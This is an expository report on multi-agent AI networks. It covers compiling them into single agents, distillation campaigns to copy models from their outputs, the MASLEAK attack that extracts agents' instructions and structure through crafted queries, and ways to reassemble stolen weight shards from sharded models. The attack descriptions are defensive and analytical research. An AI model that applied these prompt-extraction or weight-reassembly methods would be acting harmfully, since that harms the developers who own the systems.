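An owner may not need to train anything. If the agents run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, one agent can hold all the instructions and follow each set when needed. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls this compiling the network. Each agent's role becomes one or more skills, each with a short description, instructions for carrying it out, and a tool if it needs one. The rules for passing work between agents become instructions about what output each skill should provide for the next.

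For example, one of Li's networks had an agent that broke a mathematics problem into steps, another that solved it and a third that checked the solution. The compiled agent did all three jobs in a single response with a section for each. Li compared three networks with their compiled versions, all running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Single agent's accuracy | Network's tokens | Single agent's tokens |
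|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 1,407 | 616 |
| Writing Python code | 100% | 100% | 1,400 | 749 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 84% | 88% | 4,359 | 1,816 |

The single agents used 54% fewer tokens on average because the networks had to repeat the task and earlier results to every agent. They also took about half as long, mainly because one call to the model replaced three or four calls in sequence. But the perfect scores for Python mean little because Li checked only whether the code was valid Python, not whether it worked.

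Li argues that a network can be compiled exactly only if its agents run on the same model, share their whole history and can take turns without losing anything. That rules out networks whose agents have private information, run on different models, make independent attempts or argue for opposing sides. An agent that writes ten solutions in one context can see the first nine when it writes the tenth, so its attempts aren't independent.

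On this account, a debate cannot be compiled, yet Luo, Jin and colleagues trained student models on debates with some success. The two results are compatible because Li's definition requires the single agent to give every possible answer exactly as often as the network would. An owner who only wants equally good answers doesn't need such an exact match. Li's own compiled agents, whose scores differed from their networks' by up to four points, were not shown to meet the definition either.

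Compiling a large network creates a different problem, because the agent has to pick the right skill from a long list. Li tested this with artificial libraries of up to 200 skills. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. The results closely fit the curve

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ),

where N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy falls to half of α, and γ determines how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o-mini, κ was about 92 and γ about 1.7. Li describes the decline as a phase transition, but the fitted curve is fairly smooth. It gives roughly 90% at 20 skills, 72% at 50, 45% at 100 and 20% at 200.

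Similar skills cause many of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. When Li gave each skill a competitor with a similar description, such as computing an average instead of a sum, accuracy fell by 7% to 30%. With two competitors per skill, it fell by 17% to 63%. A network of specialists with closely related jobs may therefore be harder to compile than a larger one with very different jobs.

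Li's early results suggest that having the agent choose a category first, and then a skill within it, helps. This restores some of the routing that a network would have done, but within one agent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and stronger models can probably manage larger libraries, so the figure of 92 is probably not a general limit. Confusing descriptions may remain a problem even for stronger models, since GPT-4o coped with them better than GPT-4o-mini but still made many errors.

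### What the student does not inherit

Some of what a network records is useful elsewhere, but much of it is not. Luo, Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent adapting a program to a new version of a software library. It replaces an outdated function throughout the program, finds that this has broken something else, undoes the change, makes a smaller one and runs all the tests again. The edits themselves would be useless in a different program, but another agent could learn from them to reproduce a fault before fixing it, keep changes small and undo those that cause new faults. The owner could put that strategy into a model's weights, a skill file or the software that runs the agent.

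The training methods transfer ways of reasoning like these best. In *AgentArk*, a language model rated how well students checked their intermediate steps, and the average rating rose from 2.41 to 4.07 after training with step rewards. This change is much more noticeable than most of the gains in accuracy, although it depends on that model's ratings.

Private data is harder to transfer usefully. A student trained on internal traffic may memorise some of the facts in it, but those facts will be only as current as the recording, and the student may reveal them to people who should not have them. If personal assistants for a thousand users can each access only their own user's budget, a single student trained on all their records could disclose any of those budgets to anyone who asks the right question. The owner can prevent this by removing the private facts before training, but the student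 will then need another source for them.

The same applies to live state, which includes anything that has changed since the recording. In the backup example, distillation could replace the two agents' reasoning by training a student to compare the version in a server's log with the warnings in the release notes. But the student would still need access to the current log to determine which version the server is running today.

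Training doesn't transfer permissions either. In the invoice example, the owner would have to give the student credentials to both approve and pay invoices. If the company had separated the two jobs so that no single agent could pay a false invoice, combining them in the student would remove that protection, even if the student made every decision as well as the agents it replaced.

Checks by separate agents can also lose much of their value when a single student model replaces them. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its reports, and a reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of reports contain an uncaught error. If the student both writes and reviews the reports, it may overlook the same things both times. If it misses 60% of its own errors, the figure rises to 6%, even if it imitates the reviewer's style perfectly. The original agents have this problem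 too if they all run on the same weights, but their reviewer can at least start with a fresh context, without the reasoning that produced the error.

An owner can recover some of this independence by running the student several times and comparing its answers. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among ten of their student's answers to each GSM8K problem, which raised its accuracy from 52% to 67%. Voting added only four points for the same model before training. The student probably gained more because learning from several teachers had made its answers more varied. Voting improved accuracy more than the training had, but it took ten runs per problem, so the owner again needed about as much computation as running a group.

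## Can an outsider copy a network from its answers alone?

*AgentArk*'s students learned from full records of a debate, which normally only a network's owner would have. An outside customer sees only the questions they send and the final answers they receive. A customer who saves enough of these pairs can train a student model on them, but the student may be unable to work out the steps between question and answer without the agents' messages. The answers may also leave out some of what the agents knew.

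### Learning without the steps

Suppose a network receives a string of eight bits and reports the parity of four of them, meaning whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. The four bits are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, but the outsider doesn't know that. For the string 10100011, one agent finds an even number of 1s in positions 1 and 3, another finds an odd number in positions 4 and 7, and a third combines the two reports and answers "odd".

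The outsider sees only the string and the word "odd". A student that has worked out three of the four positions still matches the network's answers only half the time on random strings, which is no better than guessing. Training a neural network means making many small adjustments that reduce the error, and here almost no small adjustment reduces it. The outsider could instead try all 70 possible sets of four positions, but if 16 positions out of 32 count, there are about 601 million possible sets. The agents' reports make the problem much easier, because each of the first reports depends on just two positions, and 32 positions form only 496 pairs.

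Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove that learning a task from answers alone can take exponentially more training than learning it with the intermediate steps included. Their task is to compute the parity of a hidden half of the positions in a string of d bits. If training includes the intermediate parities, a simple neural network can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of updates it needs grows only polynomially in d and 1/ε. If training includes only the answers, then for any fixed ε the error almost always stays above 1/2 − ε unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

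The negative half of this result applies only when every update uses the full gradient, rather than an estimate from a random sample of examples. Wies and colleagues point out that a network trained on random samples can learn parities efficiently if it starts from a specially constructed state. In their experiment, a Transformer, the design behind current language models, easily learned the 32-bit task with the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

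They also prove, more generally, that a neural network can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, as long as training shows the result of every small step. But for some of these functions, under standard assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory, no polynomial-time learning method can do noticeably better than a coin toss from inputs and answers alone.

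The steps have to be small, because the theorem's upper bound on the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the number of earlier results each step depends on. Once trained, the student has to produce the steps itself, so its mistakes can add up. Wies and colleagues show that the final error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. With 15 steps and an error rate of 0.1% at each, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

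In the parity example, the answers contain enough information to identify the positions. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets of positions, so 40 examples will almost always leave only one of the 601 million. Someone who knows that the answer is a parity can find the positions quickly by solving simultaneous equations, but ordinary training doesn't find them.

*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) extends this point to a much wider class of problems. Suppose a process generates M bits one after another and the last one is the answer. If a learner that sees all M bits needs m(ε) examples to reach error ε, a learner that sees only the answers needs at most

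(40M/ε) × (1 + m(ε/24))

examples. This can be a large number, but it isn't exponential in M. The proof uses a learner that fills in the missing bits in every possible way, trains on each version, and then uses fresh answers to decide among the results. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, it would have to consider about 2^100,000 versions. The number of examples is manageable, but the computation is impossible.

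A copier doesn't need to reproduce the network's steps exactly. *CoT Information* (2025) models learning this way, with a student that trains on both the steps and the answers but is tested only on its answers. The network's messages therefore help a copier mainly by guiding it to some method that works.

### Why real networks may be easier to copy

Parity is an extreme case because a partly correct method is useless. Most paid work isn't like that. A student that has learned how a customer-service network handles refunds but not lost luggage will still answer refund questions correctly, and training can build on this.

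The student would also normally start as a language model that already knows how to read a log, compare version numbers and write code. If the network in the backup example answers that the backups are corrupt because the server runs version 5, the student can guess most of the steps behind that answer. Real answers often include reasons like this, whereas a parity is a single bit.

Outsiders can also choose their questions, whereas the parity theorem assumes random ones. For a 32-bit parity, they could send 32 strings, each with a single 1 in a different position. The answer is "odd" exactly when that position counts, so the 32 answers reveal every position that counts. Choosing questions doesn't always help. For example, if an agent signs the network's reports with a secret cryptographic key, an outsider can collect millions of signatures on reports of their choice and still be unable to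 forge a signature on a new one.

Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which tasks a model can learn from answers alone and which require the steps. They prove that some networks could be infeasible to copy from answers alone, but they don't identify any working network as one of them.

### Questions that rarely come up

Even if a student could learn every step from the answers, it would need answers that depend on each part of the network. Suppose one question in 10,000 requires a specialist agent, such as one that knows the tax rules of a small country. Anthropic counted about 16 million questions across three copying campaigns against its models. An outsider who sends that many random questions can expect about 1,600 examples of the specialist's work, and the actual number would rarely differ from that by more than 100.

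| Share of questions that need the specialist | Expected examples in 16 million | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,600 | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 16 | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.16 | 85% |

For a narrow skill, 1,600 examples may teach a capable student something useful, but 16 probably won't. The last row also applies to questions that need two specialists at once, if each specialist is needed for one question in 10,000, independently of the other. An outsider could therefore have 1,600 examples of each specialist's work and none of the two working together, which makes joint capabilities harder to copy than individual skills.

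Real copiers target their questions rather than asking at random. Anthropic observed that the prompts in the campaigns concentrated on a few valuable areas. A copier who knows about the tax specialist can ask only about tax, and 10,000 questions would then yield 10,000 examples. The calculation for random questions mainly applies to specialists that the copier doesn't know about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a student's abilities also depend on how much computing power is available to train it.

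An outsider cannot recover facts that never affect the network's answers. If two networks would give the same answers to every question with the same probabilities, no collection of answers can show which one the outsider is dealing with. For example, if an agent holds half of a split key that the network never uses, a student would learn nothing about it. This doesn't matter to an outsider who only wants to offer the same service, but it might matter to one looking for a trade secret.

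The same is true of facts that agents fail to share with one another, as in the hidden-profile tasks. A student trained on those groups' answers would copy their mistakes, and nothing in its training data would point to the right answer.

### The 2026 campaigns

The best-documented attempts to copy AI systems from outside targeted single models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning for agents. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

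According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts in these exchanges asked Claude for the reasoning behind an answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, so the labs evidently wanted the reasoning as well as the answers.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the distillation of American models by Chinese AI companies. It names six companies, the three Anthropic had identified plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models and that distillation is the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". They recommend that American companies watch for suspicious usage patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers.

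The advisory contains at least one error in its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1 first appeared.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation aimed specifically at hidden reasoning. Developers often hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or show users only a summary. OpenAI says the full text can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI said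 it had stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had risen to 15,000. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, as CyberScoop notes, published no technical evidence.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the data that copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The estimate therefore covers hidden reasoning, and a copier who needs only answers may have lost much less. Anthropic also can't count copying that it fails to detect.

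The defences led Anthropic to turn away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. Some developers also had to update their software, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new restrictions affect legitimate uses of its models.

### How much did the copiers gain?

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. It says the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three agencies belong to a government that is competing with China over AI. These interests don't make the accounts false, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

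Distillation itself is also common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate and widely used method when developers apply it to their own models, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The newsletter considers the central question to be how much Chinese labs benefit.

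Judging by the number of exchanges, some labs probably benefited more than others. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek obtained about 300 million tokens from Claude and MiniMax about 26 billion. Neither amount could replace the first stage of training, in which large models learn from trillions of tokens. But the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools requires much less data. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have helped substantially with that, since they were more than six times the number of reasoning traces in *AgentArk*'s collection. DeepSeek's 150,000 are harder to square with the claim that distillation is the core of its strategy, although Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own models.

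Controlled experiments can show more directly how much a copier gains from seeing a model's hidden reasoning. According to 许, Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the second scored 71.8%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports a similar finding. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), students that learned coding and defensive security from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

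In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that this advantage can disappear. They argue that real copiers would keep training their students after distillation, whereas researchers usually test defences before any such training. After further reinforcement learning, students trained on easily available outputs of commercial models improved their reasoning as much as students trained on the full hidden text.

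The two findings may differ because the students received different amounts of extra training. OpenAI used what it called lightweight reinforcement learning, and a student that practises for longer has more chance to discover the missing steps. If so, hiding the reasoning increases the training needed for copying but doesn't prevent it. Hiding the reasoning also disadvantages honest users, since O'Shei objects that it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

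### Is a network's internal traffic like a model's hidden reasoning?

A model's hidden reasoning and a debate between agents both record the work between a question and its answer, and both show how to break a problem into steps. The results on hidden reasoning should therefore apply to the part of a network's traffic that consists of reasoning. If a student can learn to solve a mathematics problem without seeing a model's hidden reasoning, it can probably also learn to do so without seeing the debate between five copies of that model.

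But agents also send one another facts. If a model uses no tools, its hidden reasoning depends only on the question, its weights and chance, so a capable student can often reach the same conclusion by different reasoning. However much it practices, though, a student can't learn which version the server in the backup example is running unless one of the network's answers reveals it.

Changing information also makes the training data less consistent. If the owner updates the server, the network will answer the same question differently in April than it did in March. A student trained on both answers but not the log has no information about why they differ, and may learn to give each some of the time.

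Much more material can also be missing from a network's answers. Anthropic's 45 agents used 27 million tokens to find 266 software flaws. If each report were 1,000 tokens long, the reports would make up about 1% of that total. Most of the rest was probably dead ends, but it also included the tools the agents built and their reviews of one another's findings. A customer who received the 266 reports, however, would have the most valuable product of the search without copying the network.

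Messages between agents may be easier to protect than a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's account shows that copiers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning, but a network's owner can keep the agents' messages on machines that customers can't reach. The messages can still leak, though, because the agent that writes the final answer has read some of them and may repeat their contents.

### Recovering the design instead

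An outsider may not need to train a student if the network reveals its own design. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who could only send requests and read final outputs could recover an application's instructions and tools, the number of agents, and the connections between them. With their method, MASLEAK, the attacker starts out knowing only the application's general purpose. They tried it on 810 artificial applications, each running on one of four models from 2024.

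| What they tried to recover | Average result, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Number of agents (accuracy score) | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Connections between agents (similarity) | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Agents' role descriptions, word for word | 52% to 72% |
| Task instructions, word for word | 60% to 80% |
| Tools | 35% to 71% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 87% for recovering role descriptions and instructions. That figure appears to be the average similarity in meaning between the recovered and original texts on GPT-4o, the most vulnerable model, not the share of texts recovered exactly. The method needed fewer than ten requests per application on average. Telling the agents to refuse such requests reduced the overall score only from 0.74 to 0.70.

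Larger networks leaked less, with a gradual decline as the number of agents rose from three to six, the largest size in that comparison. Information from one agent has to pass through the others before it reaches the final output, and it may be lost before then. If each agent passes an item on intact 90% of the time, the item gets through five agents 59% of the time and fifty agents about 0.5% of the time. It might therefore be much harder for an outsider to extract information from a network of hundreds, although if all the agents share the same instructions, one leak would be enough to reveal them.

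Wang and colleagues also tried the method on two commercial platforms for building such applications, Coze and CrewAI. For Coze, they had experts build three applications so they would know the correct answers. For CrewAI, they ran ten existing applications on their own machines. The tests used realistic software, but they don't show how well the method works against a company that is watching for it.

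Later research found that a network's structure is still easy to recover. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), the reconstructions scored above 0.89 out of 1 in every setting, and simple chains of agents were the easiest to reconstruct. *WebWeaver* (2026) also recovers the structure, but it assumes that the attacker controls one of the agents, which calls for different protections than an attack from outside.

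These methods recover a network's configuration, but not its weights, stored data or credentials. For a small application that runs on a rented model, the configuration may be most of what the developer contributed, and an outsider can rent the same model and rebuild the application. The copy may still contain errors. If a network has five agents and the outsider has a 72% chance of recovering each role description exactly, independently of the others, the chance of recovering all five exactly is about 19%. But a role description with the same meaning in different words will often work just as well, so an inexact copy could still be useful.

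Knowing the configuration helps an outsider much less when agents organise themselves. An outsider who recovered the prompt that Anthropic gave all 45 of its agents could start a similar network but would have to repeat the search, and the new agents might build different tools and specialise differently.

Recovering the structure can also make ordinary distillation more effective. An outsider who learns that a network has a tax specialist can direct questions to that specialist instead of waiting for one question in 10,000 to reach it by chance.

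Developers have begun looking for ways to hide a network's structure. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) proposes showing a false structure to outsiders who can see only final answers. *Illusion* (2026) addresses the harder case where the outsider also has the agents' messages, and aims to disguise the structure without changing how the network behaves. If it succeeds, the network's answers will remain just as useful for training a student model.

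## Can a network be built so that no participant can copy it?

People who run parts of a network on their own machines can see much more than its answers, and anyone who runs an agent on downloaded weights already has a copy of the model. Developers can prevent this by splitting the model's weights into parts, called shards, and giving each participant only one.

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token and passes the result on. If eight participants split a 16-layer model evenly, the first runs layers 1 and 2 and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to the second. This continues until the last participant produces the probabilities for the next token. Unlike an agent, a shard (one participant's layers) has no context or task of its own and cannot answer a question.

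Most projects that train models over the internet let every participant hold the whole model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. Pluralis Research is an exception. In *A Third Path* (2025), its founder, Long, argues that volunteers will never supply enough computing power to train a leading model, so contributors need a way to profit. If any of them could take the full weights, they could use the model privately or undercut the network's prices, leaving little income to share. Splitting the model among participants also allows it to be larger. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that a model everyone holds in full can be no larger than the smallest participant's memory allows.

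Economists call a product excludable if its seller can keep people who don't pay from using it. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, measure this for a shared model with an excludability ratio:

excludability ratio = computing power needed to make an equivalent copy by taking part ÷ computing power needed to train the original.

The ratio is close to 0 if a participant can save the weights, and 1 if taking part does not reduce a copier's costs. Long and colleagues think that anything above 0.1 would probably deter individual attackers, since a tenth of the cost of a very large model is still enormous. Pluralis Research originally aimed higher, promising in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that extracting the weights would take more computing power than training the model.

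### Collecting shards over time

Splitting a model into shards does not protect it for long. A participant can save its shard, leave, rejoin under another name and receive a different shard. The network also needs several copies of each shard in case participants drop out, and every copy gives an attacker another chance to obtain that shard.

Suppose an attacker controls a fraction p of the participating machines, or nodes. The model has S shards with R copies of each, and the network assigns nodes at random at every step. After T steps, the probability that the attacker has held every shard is

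[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

If the attacker has 0.1% of the nodes (p = 0.001) and there are eight shards with ten copies each (R = 10), Long and colleagues' rule of thumb is that success becomes likely after about 1/(pR) steps, which is 100 here. Under the full formula, the chance of success is only 2.6% at that point, but reaches 50% after about 250 steps and 95% after 500. If a step lasts 30 seconds, 250 steps take about two hours.

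### Making old shards useless

Long and colleagues' solution is to keep changing the shards so that those from different times don't fit together. Suppose shard 1 ends by multiplying its activations by a matrix V, and shard 2 begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. Together they multiply by VU. The holder of shard 1 now picks a random invertible matrix T, meaning one whose effect another matrix, T⁻¹, can undo. It sends the pair to the holder of shard 2, and they change their weights:

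V becomes VT, and U becomes T⁻¹U.

Since (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU, the model's answers stay the same. Both participants then delete T, and the process repeats with a new random matrix at the next step.

If an attacker saved shard 1 after step 3 and shard 2 after step 7, joining them would give

V T₁T₂T₃ · T₇⁻¹T₆⁻¹ … T₁⁻¹ U.

These matrices no longer cancel. To fix this, the attacker would have to insert T₄T₅T₆T₇, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix.

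A small example uses two activations, a and b, and a quarter turn, which replaces (a, b) with (−b, a).

| Shards | Shard 1 sends | Shard 2 computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both original | (3, 1) | 2a + 5b | 11 |
| Both after one turn | (−1, 3) | −5a + 2b | 11 |
| Both after two turns | (−3, −1) | −2a − 5b | 11 |
| Shard 1 after one turn, shard 2 after two | (−1, 3) | −2a − 5b | −13 |

Anyone could guess a quarter turn, but the transformations that Long and colleagues use are much harder to guess. They are mainly random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models they tested, each token has 2,048 activations, and an orthogonal matrix of that size has about 2.1 million independent numbers.

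An attacker who is present when the shards change learns that step's matrix and could use it to combine shards from neighbouring steps. The network therefore makes every new participant wait two steps before taking part.

The method works because the numbers passed between shards can be changed in any way that the next shard can undo. It would not apply directly to a network of agents, because agents exchange text that other agents have to understand.

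### The chance of getting a matching set

In Transformers, skip connections carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Since the input and output have gone through different random changes, each shard needs a matrix that converts one into the other, and this matrix depends on the changes at both ends of the shard. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs all S shards from within three consecutive steps. The chance of this happening at some point in T steps is approximately

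(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

For the attacker with 0.1% of the nodes, the chance over a million steps is about 1,000,000 × 0.03^8, or 7 in 10 million. At 30 seconds per step, a million steps take almost a year.

The result is very sensitive to the attacker's share of the nodes. The table shows the results of Long and colleagues' formulas, before approximation, for a model with eight shards and ten copies of each.

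| What the attacker needs | Steps for a 50% chance with 0.1% of nodes | With 1% of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Each shard, from any time | 250 | 25 |
| Each neighbouring pair, from within three steps | 2,700 | 36 |
| All eight shards, from within three steps | 1.2 trillion | 33,000 |

An attacker with 1% of the nodes would have an even chance of getting a matching set of all eight shards within 33,000 steps, or about 11 days. This estimate assumes that the network reassigns every participant at random. The network could slow the attacker down by keeping participants on the same shard and giving priority to those that have waited longest.

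An attacker also seems able to succeed with neighbouring pairs alone, which Long and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose it holds shards 1 and 2 together on Monday, and shards 2 and 3 together on Friday. It then has two copies of shard 2. If the model has finished training, the copies differ only because of the random matrices, so comparing them reveals the combined change. In the small example, shard 2's coefficients go from (−5, 2) to (−2, −5), which reveals the quarter turn. The attacker can use this change to fit Monday's shards to Friday's, then repeat the process along the model.

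If this works, an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes would need about 2,700 steps (less than a day) instead of 1.2 trillion. While the model is still training, the two copies would also differ in what they had learned, so the match would be approximate. But *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes ways to estimate an orthogonal matrix that aligns two independently trained models, which should be harder than aligning two versions of the same shard.

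### Cost and repair

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 random changes to Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has about half as many. At 32-bit precision, the models' answers hardly changed, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, moved by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable unless the participants kept a more precise copy on disk and applied each change to that copy. With a change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days. Their error analysis suggests that a 64-bit copy would have a relative error of about 1 in 10,000 after a million changes, which would leave it usable.

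For Llama 3.2 1B, they report that changing the shards every 30 seconds adds about 3% to response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. They put the time for one change at 0.05 seconds, which is less than 0.2% of the 30-second interval and so too short to explain the 3%. The figures would roughly agree if each of the model's 16 layers took 0.05 seconds in turn. All the tests ran on a single machine, so the delay over the internet could be quite different.

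The method also worked during training. With orthogonal matrices, three sizes of GPT-2 ended within 0.01 of their usual loss, or prediction error, and training took 1.6% longer. But it does not work with AdamW, a very common algorithm for updating weights. AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring removes the plus and minus signs that participants would need to convert the average after a change. Long and colleagues instead used Muon, a newer algorithm.

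They then tested whether an attacker with a complete but mismatched set of shards could repair it by further training. They treated each layer of a one-billion-weight Llama model as a separate shard and joined layers from different steps. The result was about as bad as an untrained model, with a perplexity above 60,000. Lowering the perplexity to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%. The excludability ratio for this attack is therefore 0.6 to 0.8, which is below Pluralis's original goal but far above 0.1.

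The true ratio could be much lower, because it depends on the most efficient attack. A model cut into eight shards has seven boundaries to repair, while the model Long and colleagues tested had a mismatch at every layer. They also retrained all the weights, although only the connections between shards were wrong. An attacker could leave the shards unchanged and train one bridge matrix for each boundary. In Llama 3.2 1B, that means adjusting about four million numbers per boundary instead of more than a billion in total. Long and colleagues did not test this approach.

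### Solving for the missing matrix

An attacker may not need any training if the same text goes through the model on two occasions. Suppose it holds shard 1 on the first occasion and records the activations leaving it, X. On the second occasion it holds shard 2 and records the activations arriving there, X′. If B is the bridge matrix, then

X′ = XB.

With at least 2,048 suitable tokens, the attacker can solve this for B in Llama 3.2 1B. Long and colleagues accept that this would reduce the excludability ratio almost to zero. They consider the attack impractical because the network sends data to random copies of each shard, so the same input is extremely unlikely to reach the attacker twice. To catch an attacker that feeds false activations into the model to make them match, they propose comparing its output with that of other copies.

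The argument about repeated inputs is convincing for training, where the attacker does not choose the data, but much weaker for a finished model that anyone can pay to use. An attacker could become a customer and send the same long document repeatedly until it had reached the attacker's own nodes twice. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, so the attacker could recognise the document's activations even after they had changed. Banning repeated text would be difficult because honest customers often start every request with the same long instructions.

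Nobody seems to have published an attack on Long and colleagues' system specifically. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) tests attacks on models disguised with orthogonal matrices, including some that try to align the weights, but it focuses on whether an attacker can recover users' text.

### Larger training runs

Pluralis has since trained larger split models, probably without this protection. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights that 330 contributor nodes helped to train over 40 days in May and June 2026. The training used AdamW. New contributors also loaded slightly old copies of their shards and updated them by averaging them with other copies, which would fail if random matrices had changed the shards in the meantime. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* does not list the protection among the research behind the system,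 and its *Overview* describes defences against hostile participants as "not yet implemented".

The main obstacle to copying Pluralis-8B was that contributors could hold only the middle five of its seven shards. Pluralis ran the first and last, which contained 12 of the model's 32 layers. Of the 208 clients admitted, 106 left and were later readmitted. If each admission had assigned a contributor to one of the five shards at random, the contributor would have needed about 11 admissions on average to see all five. They would still have had to train replacements for the 12 layers Pluralis ran.

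Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. That may be true of the contributors, but Pluralis also had nodes in the middle shards and saved copies of the weights, so it could have assembled the whole model. Contributors had to trust the company not to.

Long and colleagues' probabilities also don't fit a run with few participants well. Pluralis-8B had about 60 contributor nodes at a time, so each node was more than 1% of the total. In September 2026, Pluralis tested a 13-billion-weight model on 62.4 billion tokens, mainly to try out a new way of coordinating participants and passing activations between them.

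### Secure computation and trusted hardware

Secure multi-party computation gives a stronger guarantee by using secret sharing to hide the weights even from the participants computing with them. Suppose two participants hold shares 3 and 8 of a weight whose value is 11, and do all their arithmetic modulo 17. To multiply the weight by 2, each participant doubles its own share, giving 6 and 16. These add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17, the same result as 11 × 2, and neither participant has learned the weight.

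Two participants who hold 3 and 8 as shares of a weight of 11 can also refresh their shares. If the first adds 4 and the second subtracts 4, they hold 7 and 4, which still add up to 11. An attacker who combines the old 3 with the new 4 gets 7 instead of 11. Long and colleagues' method is similar, but it gives every participant working layers of the model in a disguised form. Here, a single share reveals nothing about the weight, however much computing power an attacker has. This stronger guarantee still depends on the participants not pooling too many shares from the same period.

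The drawback is the amount of communication. Multiplying by a known number is easy, but multiplying two hidden numbers requires the participants to exchange messages, and a language model also uses functions more complicated than multiplication. The median network delay among Pluralis-8B's contributors was 28 milliseconds. At that delay, if a 32-layer model needed 50 rounds of messages per layer, the participants would spend about 45 seconds waiting for every token. Long and colleagues reject cryptographic methods because of their overhead at this scale, but give no measurements.

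Another approach is trusted hardware, a special processor that hides the data it is using from the machine's owner and signs a certificate showing which code is running. A model's developer can check the certificate before sending the weights. The processor works on ordinary numbers rather than secret shares, so it avoids the messages that secret sharing requires, and a single machine can run the whole model. But participants need suitable chips, and NVIDIA offers this protection mainly on datacentre products. In Pluralis-8B's network, 55% of contributor nodes used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards.

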